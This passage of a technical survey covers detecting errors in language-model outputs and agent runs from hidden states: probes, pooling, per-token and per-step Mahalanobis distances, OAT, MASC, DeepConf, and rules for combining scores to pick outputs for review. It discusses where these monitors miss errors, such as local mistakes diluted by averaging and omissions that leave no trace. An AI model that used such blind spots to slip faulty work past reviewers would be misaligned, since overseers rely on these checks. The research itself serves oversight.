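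The last-token probe's weak result contrasts with Klassert's, partly because the probes were trained differently. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the last-token probe on the model's own reasoning, its AUROC averaged 0.86. When they trained it on responses placed in a fixed template, its AUROC averaged 0.53, while mean pooling still reached 0.84. The template always ended with the unfinished sentence "The above content is", so the probe probably learned from a kind of final token that did not appear in the test. Klassert used the end of the code in both training and testing.

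A single token is sensitive to such changes. In the harmfulness study, last-token scores moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. On LiveCodeBench, Klassert got AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.88 from the first code token alone, but 0.72 to 0.82 when he trained and tested on tokens from random positions in the code. A system that relies on one token should therefore use a position that means the same thing in every output.

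Mean pooling's success in this study is little evidence that it can detect a single error. The harmfulness traces had a median length of about 590 tokens, but a model planning a harmful answer probably discusses the harmful subject through much of its reasoning, and averaging works well when a weak signal is spread over many tokens. The running average also became less responsive as the trace grew, because each new token has less weight, with the 600th counting for only 1/600 of the average.

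The study's mathematical task is closer to local error detection, and results there were weaker. Max-pooled probes had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on competition problems and 0.31 to 0.76 on grade-school problems. Classifiers that used changes in the probe's score over time nearly reached their best performance after 5% of the reasoning, about 40 tokens of a median trace. Few of the errors can have happened by then, so problem difficulty is again a likely explanation for the classifiers' performance.

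### Why a good summary can miss a wrong step

Mean pooling preserves in full whatever all tokens of a text have in common, such as topic, style and the shared offset described earlier, but dilutes anything particular to one token. This makes it ideal for finding documents on the same subject, where the exact wording of one sentence should make little difference, but bad at keeping a local error.

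Two copies of a proof might differ only in whether the result holds everywhere or almost everywhere. A search engine should give them nearly the same vector, since anyone looking for one would want to find the other, but an error detector has to tell them apart. A pooled vector can therefore do very well on tests of overall meaning and still fail to capture the error. It may even do well on those tests because it omits the small differences that matter to a reviewer.

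### When one vector is enough

A single vector is a reasonable choice for short outputs. The arithmetic problems in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* had two to four steps, and the programs in Klassert's main Qwen3-Coder dataset averaged 133 tokens and about 18 lines. Neither study supports using one for a proof of several thousand tokens.

In longer outputs, a single vector carries the error only if the error changes what follows, such as a wrong sign that runs through the rest of a calculation or a misread requirement that shapes a whole program. For mean pooling, the error should also come early enough to affect many tokens. For the last-token summary, information about the error has to remain in use until the end, or at least persist in the final state.

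Labels matter as much as length. All the probes above were trained on labeled examples of right and wrong outputs, or harmful and harmless ones, so they could find a useful direction among thousands. Yuan and colleagues compared their supervised probe with an unsupervised method that searches the same hidden states for a direction related to truth. The probe's AUROC was 0.95, and the unsupervised method's was 0.72. A system that has only trusted outputs has to rely on distance from those outputs, and random variation in the irrelevant directions can then hide an error that the vector still carries.

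A probe does not need many labels. Yuan and colleagues' probe reached 0.956 on Qwen2.5-3B with twenty training problems. But the labels need to come from similar tasks. Klassert's probes trained on LiveCodeBench had AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.65 on BigCodeBench-Instruct, even with the best token position for each model. Labels from several answers to the same problem are especially useful because they show whether a probe detects errors or only how hard the problem is.

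None of these studies sorts errors by how far they spread, but the mechanism suggests that an error is least likely to spread when a correct output would have continued in the same way. A program that fails only on an empty list can match a correct one except for the missing check. A proof may skip the justification for a claim that happens to be true, and a report may give a wrong date that it never uses again. Errors in the last few lines have little text left to affect, although the last token may still reflect them.

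The misquoted theorem in ChatGPT's First Proof submission is probably another example. The proof states that the published result holds everywhere, which gave it the conclusion it needed, so the argument could continue as if the gap had been closed. The sentences that follow need not show the mistake, so a reader would have to check the theorem against its source to find it.

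## Scoring tokens, lines and steps separately

An error that leaves the rest of the output unchanged, as the misquoted theorem probably does, can be detected only where it occurs. A detector therefore needs a separate score for each part of the output, and its designer has to decide what counts as a part and what to compare each part with.

### Choosing the unit

| Unit | Noise | Cost | Use to a reviewer |
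|---|---|---|---|
| Token | High, because much of the state reflects which word it is | Thousands of scores per output | Marks an exact place, but one word rarely explains a problem |
| Fixed window of tokens | Lower, if the tokens are partly independent | Trivial to split, though overlapping windows multiply the scores | Can begin or end in mid-sentence |
| Line of code | High for short lines | Trivial to split | Familiar to programmers, but a bug can span several lines |
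| Sentence or reasoning step | Lower, but varies with length | Needs a splitting rule that works on messy text | Usually a complete claim that someone can check |
| Agent action | Low if the detector reads every action at the same point | The log already marks the boundaries | Shows what the agent did, but one action can include pages of reasoning |

Computing the scores takes little extra compute if the system captures hidden states during generation. A Mahalanobis distance in 4,096 dimensions takes about 17 million multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion to process one token. Scoring every token at one layer therefore adds about 0.2% to the multiplications. After scoring a token, the system can discard its hidden state and keep only the score.

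Units longer than a token bring back the dilution problem on a smaller scale, because the tokens in each unit have to be reduced to one vector or number. Suppose a wrong phrase covers $m$ tokens, each shifted by $a$ standard deviations, and the other tokens are independent noise. Averaging over a window of $w$ tokens that contains the whole phrase gives a standardised shift of $ma/\sqrt{w}$. If the window lies inside the phrase, the shift is $a\sqrt{w}$, so the shift is largest when the window covers exactly the phrase.

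If each token of a ten-token phrase in a 3,000-token proof is shifted by 2, the shift is 2 for a single token, 6.3 for a ten-token window, 2.8 for a 50-token step and 0.4 for the whole proof. The highest of 3,000 normal token scores is about 3.5, so the individual tokens would go unnoticed. The highest of 60 normal step scores is about 2.3, so the wrong step would stand out only slightly. The ten-token window would stand out clearly if it covered the whole phrase. Overlapping windows avoid the risk that a fixed grid cuts the phrase in half, which would leave a shift of only 3.2 on each side.

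Nobody knows the length of an error in advance, so a detector could use several window sizes at once, but this creates more chances for a false alarm. For a review queue, a sensible compromise is to score short windows and display the scores by line or step, so that the reviewer sees a complete claim.

### From an output to a list of scores

Most of the methods below follow the same procedure:

1. Split the output into units, using the same rule for new outputs and trusted ones.
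2. Take one hidden state per unit. This can be the average over its tokens, the state at its last token, or the state just before it begins.
3. Collect the same states from trusted outputs to form the reference set.
4. Measure how far each new state lies from the reference.
5. Standardise the distance. If the distances of trusted units have mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$, a unit at distance $s$ gets the score $(s-m)/v$.

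When the system scores a trusted output, it must exclude that output from the reference, because an output looks more normal when compared with itself. In an experiment with 21 trusted runs, Naagarajan and Streif got an AUROC of 0.842 when each successful run stayed in its own reference and 0.781 when they removed it.

Trusted outputs can contain bad units, since a correct final answer may follow a wrong step, but these may have little effect on detection. When Naagarajan and Streif mixed failed runs into the reference until they made up 30% of it, the AUROC hardly changed (0.849 against 0.842), because most steps in a failed run are normal. The result might differ for an error that recurs throughout the trusted outputs, since the detector would learn to treat it as normal.

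Scoring small units also makes the reference easier to estimate. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With mean pooling, 500 trusted outputs supply 500 vectors, too few to invert the matrix without correction. At 200 tokens each, the same outputs supply 100,000 token states. These states are correlated, so they provide less information than 100,000 independent ones would, but still far more than the 500 pooled vectors.

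### Mahalanobis distance for every token

In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to individual tokens. They started with a model's responses to a set of prompts, each graded for quality. At each layer, they fitted a mean and covariance to the hidden states of all tokens in the good responses. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance of every token in a new response and averaged over the tokens to get one number per layer. As shown earlier, averaging the distances dilutes a local error less than averaging the hidden states would, but the highest distance would show the error more clearly.

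A second version subtracts each token's distance to a background set of tokens that the model generated for unrelated prompts. A rare surname is far from both sets, so the subtraction removes much of its novelty.

The final stage uses labels to train a linear regression that predicts response quality. A model with 32 layers produces 32 highly correlated distances per response, which Vazhentsev and colleagues first reduced to ten principal components. They fitted the reference and the regression on separate parts of the training data, so that the distances used to train the regression came from responses that were not in the reference. The regression can also treat a *smaller* distance at some layer as a bad sign, which a plain novelty score cannot do.

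They tested the method on eleven datasets, including summarisation, question answering and school mathematics, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, tracks the average quality of the remaining responses as the system discards others, starting with the most suspicious. A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

Without the regression, distances between averaged hidden states scored close to zero or below on most datasets. Token distances did better on every dataset except the dialogue summaries of SamSum, where the two scored similarly. This improvement fits the dilution argument, though the larger number of reference vectors may also have helped. Middle layers usually worked best, but someone with no labelled errors would not know which layer to pick. Restricting the reference set to good responses raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD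 and TruthfulQA.

The table gives results for the regression with Llama, using the version that subtracts the background distance. "Probability" is the probability that the model assigned to its whole response.

| Dataset | Probability alone | Distances with regression | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MedQUAD (long medical answers) | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
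| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA (short facts) | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Combining distances with probability gave the best average rank of the fourteen methods in the main comparison. But the method helped most on multiple-choice questions, where there is very little output to dilute an error, and was almost useless on news summaries.

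A test on separate claims within long answers is closer to local error detection. In this test, the regression on token distances detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.62 for the claim's probability and 0.72 for CCP, a more refined probability score. Combining the distances with CCP raised the AUROC to 0.75, so the distances add information, although they are weak predictors by themselves.

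The method added 5% to 8% to generation time, whereas methods that sample several responses added more than 300%. But when Vazhentsev and colleagues trained the combined regression on other datasets, its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.35 to 0.12, below the 0.28 that probability achieves without training.

### Lines of code

Code is easier to score than prose because tests can identify trusted outputs and line breaks divide them into units. A simple line-level detector can take the hidden state at the end of each line, which can draw on the whole line through causal attention, and measure its distance from the end-of-line states in programs that passed their tests. Alternatively, it can score every token and give the line its highest token score, so that the other tokens in a long expression don't mask a single wrong variable name.

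If labelled bugs are available, a trained probe can replace the distance, as in Klassert's experiments. Without labels, the detector has to treat unusual lines as suspicious, and many lines are unusual only because they contain a long string or a rarely used library.

Missing lines are harder to detect. If a program lacks the check for an empty list, no token, line or step corresponds to the mistake. A detector can find it only if the next line looks out of place without the check. The same difficulty arises in proofs that skip a case and in agents that stop too early.

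### Distance at each step of an agent's run

Stopping too early was the most common failure in Naagarajan and Streif's experiment. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers by calling tools. A program judged each run by the final state of the database, so a run could fail even if the agent ended the conversation politely. Replaying the failed runs revealed a point after which success was impossible in only 66 of 596 cases. In the other 530, the agent stopped while the task was still achievable.

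With $h_t$ as the final-layer state just before step $t$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the trusted means and standard deviations, and $d$ as the number of coordinates, the per-step distance introduced earlier is

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert\frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2$$

The formula divides coordinate by coordinate inside the norm, and a typical normal step scores about 1 whatever the model's width. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, it ignores correlations between coordinates, but it needs only 8,192 fitted numbers for a 4,096-dimensional state instead of millions, so it can work with very few trusted runs. In the smaller experiment, which had 21 successes, AUROC stayed above 0.8 even when the reference contained only five successes.

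In the main experiment, with its 660 runs and 64 trusted successes, the distance did better than simpler signals:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Per-step distance of hidden states | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the transcript's text embedding | 0.551 |
| Verdict of another language model (Mistral-24B) | 0.433 |

The text embedding's poor result depends partly on the simulated customer. When only the customer model changed, from GPT-4o to an open model, the embedding's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the per-step distance's rose from 0.781 to 0.810. A team with real customers should test both methods instead of assuming that hidden states have an advantage of 0.24.

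Some failures leave an obvious trace, such as an error message from a tool. Naagarajan and Streif removed all runs with such messages from a larger pool, which left 73 failures and 62 successes. On these runs, the per-step distance had an AUROC of 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720), which is better than chance but too low to rank runs well for review.

The tests also covered agents that used a calculator to solve math problems, where a failure is a confident wrong answer. AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 on school math and from 0.70 to 0.76 on questions about financial reports. Wrong answers generally moved the hidden state less than giving up did.

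Hidden states and text embeddings can each reveal errors that the other misses. One agent tried to exchange items using an invented order number, #W0000000. The request read like any other, so the text embedding didn't reveal the error, but the hidden state was clearly abnormal. Another agent transferred the customer to a human as its first and only action. The text embedding reflected the unusual wording, but the hidden state was close to normal.

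The failures in this experiment shifted many coordinates slightly, so a distance over all coordinates could detect them, even though noise from thousands of irrelevant directions can hide an error. Naagarajan and Streif also searched for individual features that would separate failed runs from successful ones. The best features had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.64 to 0.80 for the full distance on the same data. A wrong sign in a proof might affect far fewer directions, in which case this distance would do worse.

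The highest-scoring step also may not be where the failure began. It matched the labelled step in 12%, 31% and 53% of cases on three sets of failures by Llama agents. These figures are hard to interpret because most of the labels mark the point where the agent gave up.

### Movement between steps

A step's hidden state can look normal on its own even when the change from the previous step is unusual. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) treat the sequence of step states as a path and look for sudden changes. They project the state of each step $t$ onto a few directions to get $z_t$. Their features include the size of the move from the previous step, $\lVert z_t - z_{t-1}\rVert$, and how much that move differs from the one before it, $\lVert z_t - 2z_{t-1} + z_{t-2}\rVert$.

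Differences remove any offset that all steps of an output share, but they add noise. If step states are independent with variance 1 in some direction, the first difference has variance 2 and the second has variance 6.

Scores based on movement between steps can also point to the wrong step. Suppose successive steps have positions 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0, so that only the third is abnormal. The position moves by 6 into the third step and by 6 in the opposite direction into the fourth. The change in movement therefore has size 6 at the third step and 12 at the fourth, so a detector that picks the largest value flags the step after the error.

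Alvarez and Baheri describe their score in terms of optimal transport, which measures the cost of turning one distribution into another. Here, one of the distributions is a single point $\phi_t$, made up of a step's position, movement and change in movement. The cost then reduces to

$$(\phi_t-\mu)^{\top}A(\phi_t-\mu)+\text{constant}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean for correct steps and $A$ weights the directions. With the inverse covariance as $A$, this is a Mahalanobis distance applied to movement as well as position.

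One of the two detectors in the experiments, the "teacher", centres each solution on the average of its own correct steps, so it can only be used when the correct steps are already known. It detected wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.91 on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with labelled errors. Alvarez and Baheri present it as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states, not as a usable detector.

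The teacher may be misleading even as an upper bound. It subtracts the average of the correct steps, and each correct step pulls that average towards itself. If all steps come from the same distribution with variance 1 and four of them are correct, the remaining variance is 0.75 for a correct step and 1.25 for a wrong one. Over 16 independent directions (the number the teacher keeps), squared length alone would then give an AUROC of about 0.84, even though correct and wrong steps came from the same distribution.

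The student is a recurrent network trained on step labels and the teacher's scores, but it uses only hidden states to score a new output. Its AUROC on ProcessBench was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for a linear probe. It correctly identified the first error in 34% of cases, while a simple score based on the language model's uncertainty about each token did so in 46%. When Alvarez and Baheri trained the student on one model's hidden states and tested it on another's, AUROCs fell to between 0.33 and 0.59.

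They also prove that a threshold can find the first error with high probability if that error moves the path further than the normal steps before it do. This condition matters because no method based on the geometry of hidden states is guaranteed to find a wrong step whose hidden states look like those of a correct one.

### Learning what a successful run looks like

OAT, proposed by Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, also uses the order of steps but learns only from successful runs. They collected 103 successful and 88 failed runs of an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B, with about seven steps each. For each step, they averaged the final-layer states of its tokens and reduced the result to 64 dimensions. Using only the last token's state worked clearly worse. They suggest that errors often appear in the middle of a step, in its reasoning or in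 the arguments of a tool call.

OAT fits a smooth curve (a natural cubic spline) through the step vectors. A small network updates an internal state according to how the curve changes, then uses that state to reconstruct each step vector. The score of step $t$ is the squared reconstruction error, $\lVert h_t-\hat{h}_t\rVert^2$. Since the network was trained only on successful runs, it should reconstruct unfamiliar behaviour less accurately. The curve depends on later steps as well as earlier ones, so the method suits finished runs better than live monitoring.

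Yeh and colleagues tested how well the scores pick out the steps that contributed to a failure:

| Method | AUROC within a failed run | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One step chosen at random | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5, asked to find the errors | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| One-class SVM, each step scored alone | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Isolation forest, each step scored alone | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| OAT with a threshold | 0.63 | 0.44 |

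OAT's F1 is much higher than GPT-5's, but the two classical anomaly detectors, which ignore the order of steps, come close to OAT. Most of the gain therefore comes from comparing steps with successful ones, and modelling the order of steps adds only a little.

On Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, OAT had an AUROC of 0.76 despite having trained on a different kind of agent. This required adjusting the new step vectors to match the spread and correlations of the training data. The adjustment used the test runs without any labels, and results were worse when Yeh and colleagues excluded each run from the data used to adjust it.

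Three failures show the limits of the scores. In one, an agent had to find transactions for a cryptocurrency discussed in a paper. At step 5, it noticed that the paper it had retrieved did not focus on any particular coin, but it decided to count transactions for two popular ones anyway. At step 6, it wrote faulty code to do this. Both steps scored high, but only step 6 exceeded the threshold, so OAT reported the faulty code but not the decision that led to it.

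In another, the agent failed at step 1 to recognise which tool it needed. OAT gave that step a low score and gave its highest scores to later steps, including step 11, where the agent said it could not open the file. In the third, an agent paged through a long list of code changes and wrongly concluded that the one it was looking for did not exist. OAT did not flag the conclusion, although its scores had risen steadily during the search.

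A reviewer who opens such a run should therefore read backwards from the flagged step. The threshold is too low for choosing which runs to review, because Yeh and colleagues set it so that 20% of steps in successful runs exceed it. If steps were independent, a successful seven-step run would have a 79% chance of at least one flag.

### Harmless novelty and ordinary errors

Scoring units separately makes false alarms from unusual but harmless content more of a problem. One rare surname hardly changes the average over a whole proof, but it can get the highest score in the output when scored on its own. Numbers are another common source of false alarms, since their hidden states can be extremely large in some models. A table in the middle of an essay, a switch to another language, or a correct but unusual method can also look abnormal.

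Because wrong steps are rare, flagging even a small share of harmlessly unusual steps sharply lowers precision. If one step in a hundred is wrong, and a detector flags 80% of wrong steps and the 5% of correct steps that are unusual but harmless, only about 14% of its flags are right. Even in one of OAT's successful cases, two of the flagged steps contained muddled reasoning but ended in sensible tool calls, so the annotators had not marked them as errors.

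Conversely, a wrong step can look ordinary. "I could not find it" is a normal thing for an agent to write, and whether it is an error depends on whether the item exists. In *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed text embeddings for steps in part of Who&When. The averages for normal and wrong steps were only 0.25 apart, while the distance among normal steps was 1.45. They conclude that a step in isolation is not enough to reveal an error.

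The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 1.45 is a distance over hundreds of dimensions. The spread along any one direction could be much smaller than 0.25, so a classifier that used the right direction might still separate the two groups. The conclusion holds for a detector that measures only total distance, because it couldn't distinguish the gap between the groups from ordinary spread.

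### Comparing units of the same kind

Some harmless parts of an output look novel because they are compared with parts of a different kind. Suppose that in trusted programs, import lines have an average distance of 20 with a standard deviation of 2, while lines with calculations average 30 with a standard deviation of 5. With equal numbers of both, the pooled average is 25 and the pooled standard deviation is about 6.3.

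Suppose an import line scores 28 and a calculation line scores 35. Against the pooled reference, the calculation looks more suspicious, at 1.6 standard deviations above average compared with 0.5 for the import. Compared with other lines of the same type, the import is 4 standard deviations above average and the calculation is only 1. The import might name a library that does not exist, and the pooled reference would have hidden that error.

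Position needs similar treatment because the spread of hidden states changes as a text goes on. A detector could keep separate means and standard deviations for the first step, the next few steps and the rest, or compare each token with trusted tokens at similar positions. Vazhentsev and colleagues subtract the distance to a background set, which serves a related purpose without explicit groups and improved their results on average.

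Smaller groups give less reliable estimates. With 20 independent trusted units in a group, the standard deviation is uncertain by about 16%, so a rare type of line may need to share a reference with similar types.

Grouping can also hide the error. If a detector compares an agent's decision to hand over to a human only with other hand-overs, the decision will look normal even when the agent should have continued. The groups should depend on facts that do not involve that decision, such as a step's position or the task the customer requested.

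A more flexible approach is to predict what should come next. Shen and colleagues' MASC predicts the text embedding of the next step from the task, the previous steps and the roles of the agents that took them. A step gets a high anomaly score if it differs from the prediction or if the prediction is far from a learned prototype of normal steps. On the two parts of Who&When, MASC had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.76, compared with 0.73 and 0.67 for a supervised classifier based on sentence embeddings.

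Shen and colleagues describe MASC as unsupervised because it trains only on normal behaviour. But Who&When contains only failed runs, so selecting normal steps for training probably required the dataset's error labels. OAT, which did train on successful runs, gained much less from context. Neither experiment isolates the effect of matching units by type or position, so a team building a detector should test both pooled and matched references on the same known errors before choosing one.

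## Combining step scores by a fixed rule

Reviewers read whole outputs, so a selector that scores every step must combine the step scores into one score per output. The simplest way is a fixed rule, such as taking the average or the maximum, which needs no training. Using a different rule can change which of two outputs a reviewer sees.

### Six rules applied to two outputs

Suppose two outputs have ten steps each, with these scores (higher means more unusual):

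- Output A: 0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 6.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1
- Output B: 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.7, 2.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3

Output A has one very unusual step. Output B has none, but most of its steps are slightly off. In the formulas below, $s_t$ is the score of step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $s_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th highest score.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
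| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t$ | 1.00 | 1.60 | B |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 6.00 | 2.30 | A |
| Mean of the top $k=3$ | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_{[i]}$ | 2.57 | 2.20 | A |
| Quantile, $q=0.9$ | $s_{[T-\lceil qT\rceil+1]}$ | 0.90 | 2.20 | B |
| Worst window of $w=3$ steps | $\max_j\frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=j}^{j+w-1}s_t$ | 2.43 | 2.00 | A |
| Last score | $s_T$ | 0.10 | 2.30 | B |

If a reviewer has time to check only one output, three of the rules select A and three select B. The better choice depends on what the errors look like. Step 5 of output A could contain a misquoted theorem or a harmless rare name, and output B could be based on a misreading of the task or solve it by an unusual method.

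The top-$k$ mean and the worst window both lie between the maximum and the mean. They equal the maximum when $k$ or $w$ is 1, and the mean when $k$ or $w$ is $T$. Only the worst window has to average adjacent steps. If the last step of output A also scored 6.0, the mean of the top three would rise from 2.57 to 4.30, but the worst window would stay at 2.43 because no window of three steps contains both errors.

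For the 100-step outputs used earlier, the mean of the top three scores is a good compromise between the maximum and the overall mean. When ten steps shift by 2, its AUROC is about 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the maximum and 0.92 for the overall mean. Its AUROC stays above 0.99 when a single step shifts by 6. When all 100 steps shift by 0.5, its AUROC is about 0.88, better than the maximum's 0.80 but well below the overall mean's.

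A quantile below the maximum does not depend on how extreme the highest scores are. If step 5 of output A scored 60 instead of 6, the mean would rise to 6.4, but the 0.9 quantile would stay at 0.9. This insensitivity protects a token-level detector from the few tokens with enormous hidden states, but it also hides short errors. In a 3,000-token proof, the 0.9 quantile is the 301st highest token score, so a wrong sentence of 50 tokens barely changes it.

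The use of quantiles to combine scores comes from work on model cascades, in which a small model answers easy requests and passes hard ones to a larger model. A cascade combines the small model's uncertainty about each token into one number and uses it to decide whether to pass the request on, much as a selector decides whether to send an output to a reviewer. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) gave an early account, in *Language Model Cascades*, of how sums and averages can hide a few very uncertain tokens among many predictable ones. In one French-to-English translation, the model was nearly certain of most tokens and very unsure of a few, but the sum of the log-probabilities still made the translation look fairly safe.

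Gupta and colleagues proposed using quantiles of the token log-probabilities instead of their sum or average. The lowest quantile is the log-probability of the least likely token, which corresponds to the maximum rule here. Quantiles could work better than sums and averages, but no single quantile worked well on every dataset.

Some detectors estimate the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. The natural rules for combining these probabilities are the minimum, $\min_t p_t$, and the product, $\prod_t p_t$. If each $p_t$ is conditional on all earlier steps being correct, the product is the probability that the whole output is correct.

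These two rules can also disagree. Suppose two outputs have ten steps each. Output A has a probability of 0.30 at step 5 and 0.99 everywhere else, while output B has 0.99 for its first three steps and 0.80 for the other seven. A looks worse by the minimum (0.30 versus 0.80 for B), but B looks worse by the product (0.20 versus 0.27 for A), because seven probabilities of 0.80 lower the product more than a single 0.30 does. The product also falls as an output gets longer, even if every step is very likely to be correct.

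### Four rules on thirteen datasets

Naagarajan and Streif chose the maximum before their experiment, reasoning that a run is only as normal as its least normal step. Afterwards they compared the maximum with the mean, the mean of the top three and the last score on 13 datasets. They list AUROCs for ten of these and report that the other three follow the same pattern. The first four rows below cover the customer-service agents, and the rest cover the calculator agents, which work on school mathematics (GSM8K) or financial reports (FinQA).

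| Dataset and agent | Runs | Mean | Top three | Maximum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail, Llama-8B | 165 | 0.762 | 0.765 | **0.781** | 0.710 |
| Airline, Llama-70B | 50 | 0.802 | **0.851** | 0.834 | 0.816 |
| Retail, Llama-8B | 115 | 0.440 | 0.413 | 0.473 | **0.482** |
| Airline and retail, Llama-8B, open customer model | 150 | 0.651 | 0.725 | **0.810** | 0.596 |
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | 100 | 0.659 | **0.681** | 0.645 | 0.646 |
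| GSM8K, Qwen-7B | 1,319 | **0.754** | 0.752 | 0.733 | 0.718 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-24B | 300 | 0.657 | 0.655 | 0.631 | **0.669** |
| GSM8K, Qwen-32B | 300 | 0.840 | **0.853** | 0.809 | 0.656 |
| FinQA, Llama-8B | 191 | **0.766** | 0.765 | 0.726 | 0.758 |
| FinQA, Mistral-24B | 191 | 0.743 | 0.749 | **0.760** | 0.690 |

The maximum is best or tied on only three of the 13 datasets. The mean of the top three beats it significantly on three (the p-values are 0.000, 0.004 and 0.004), although these tests were exploratory. The largest gains over the maximum are about 0.04, for Qwen-32B on GSM8K and Llama-8B on FinQA. (The text of the paper places a gain of that size on the largest arithmetic dataset, but the figures for that dataset show only 0.02.)

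Naagarajan and Streif attribute the pattern to differences in how the failures look. They say a wrong arithmetic answer mildly disturbs several steps, so it helps to combine a few high scores. In a customer-service run, the step where the agent gives up dominates, which favours the maximum. The averages are consistent with this explanation. Over the six arithmetic rows, the mean of the top three scores has an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the maximum. Over the four customer-service rows, the mean of the top three averages 0.69 and the maximum 0.72.

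The part about giving up fits less well with the last column. Agents usually give up at or near the end of a run, so the last score should do nearly as well as the maximum. But with the open customer model, it reaches only 0.596, compared with 0.810 for the maximum. The most unusual step must often come earlier, perhaps when the agent first gets into difficulty.

Some of these comparisons also rest on very little data. All four rules do worse than chance on the retail runs, but those runs include only five successes, so that row can't help us choose a rule. The 70B agent had 11 successes. Many runs were too short for the rule to matter much. In the first row, 27 of the 144 failures consist of a single action, for which all four rules give the same score.

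The choice of rule can change an experiment's conclusion. With Mistral-24B on GSM8K, a text embedding has an AUROC of 0.669. The hidden-state distance does worse (0.631) when the rule takes the maximum step score, but ties with the embedding when it takes the last one. Naagarajan and Streif kept the maximum throughout, because choosing a rule after seeing which one repairs a bad result would make the comparison unfair. A team can tune the rule fairly by choosing it on one set of known errors and measuring its performance on another.

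### Windows of low confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tried rules that lie between a single token's score and an average over the whole output, under the name DeepConf. They score tokens by the model's confidence in its next word instead of by hidden states. At position $i$, if $P_i(1),\dots,P_i(k)$ are the $k$ highest next-token probabilities, the token's confidence is

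$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

A high value means the model is confident. The alternatives then have very little probability, and the minus sign turns the large negative logarithms of those probabilities into large positive numbers. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.3, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.7.

DeepConf then averages the confidence over overlapping windows of, typically, 2,048 tokens. It has three local rules, in which low values are suspicious:

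- *Lowest group confidence* takes the window with the lowest average. This is the worst-window rule with the sign reversed.
- *Bottom 10% confidence* averages the lowest tenth of the windows, much like a top-$k$ mean.
- *Tail confidence* averages the final 2,048 tokens, so it resembles the last score but is less noisy.

Fu and colleagues used these rules to choose among 512 sampled solutions to each problem. They kept the 10% with the highest confidence and took a vote on the final answer, weighted by confidence. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly. The first column averages 23 combinations of model and benchmark, and the other two show results for two different models on the HMMT 2025 competition.

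| How the 10% were chosen | Average | DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, plain majority vote | 83.0 | 69.6 | 92.9 |
| Average confidence | 83.9 | 84.3 | 80.3 |
| Bottom 10% confidence | 84.0 | 79.5 | 90.5 |
| Lowest group confidence | 84.4 | 79.0 | 92.0 |
| Tail confidence | 84.5 | 83.9 | 88.9 |
| Confidence over the first tenth of the solution | 81.9 | 69.1 | 90.6 |

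The local rules look much stronger than this in the paper's main comparison because it applies the 10% filter to them but not to average confidence. For DeepSeek-8B on HMMT, that comparison gives 69.9% for the average and 83.9% for the tail. With the same filter, the average reaches 84.3%, so nearly all of the tail's gain over the average comes from the filter.

The best local rule improves on the global average by less than one percentage point on average. Individual cases show larger differences, but neither rule is consistently better. With GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, selecting by average confidence scores 12.6 points below a plain vote, while selecting by the lowest group scores only 0.9 points below it. With DeepSeek-8B, selecting by average confidence scores more than five points higher than selecting by the lowest group.

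This is a weak test of local error detection, because a vote can give the right answer even when the rule ranks many individual solutions badly. The windows are also long. On HMMT, DeepSeek-8B wrote about 29,000 tokens per solution, so a 2,048-token window covers about 7% of a solution. That length suits finding a long passage of hesitation, which Fu and colleagues associate with words such as "wait" and "however", but a wrong 50-token sentence makes up only about one-fortieth of the window.

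Lowest group confidence has a practical advantage over an average because it can never rise as the text gets longer. Once one window drops below the threshold, the solution's score will stay below it, so the system can stop generating that solution. On the 2025 AIME competition, stopping early in this way and sampling fewer solutions once the votes agreed reduced the number of tokens GPT-OSS-120B generated by 85%, with 97.9% of answers correct compared with 97.1% for a full majority vote. A review system can use a maximum in the same way to flag an output while the model is still writing it.

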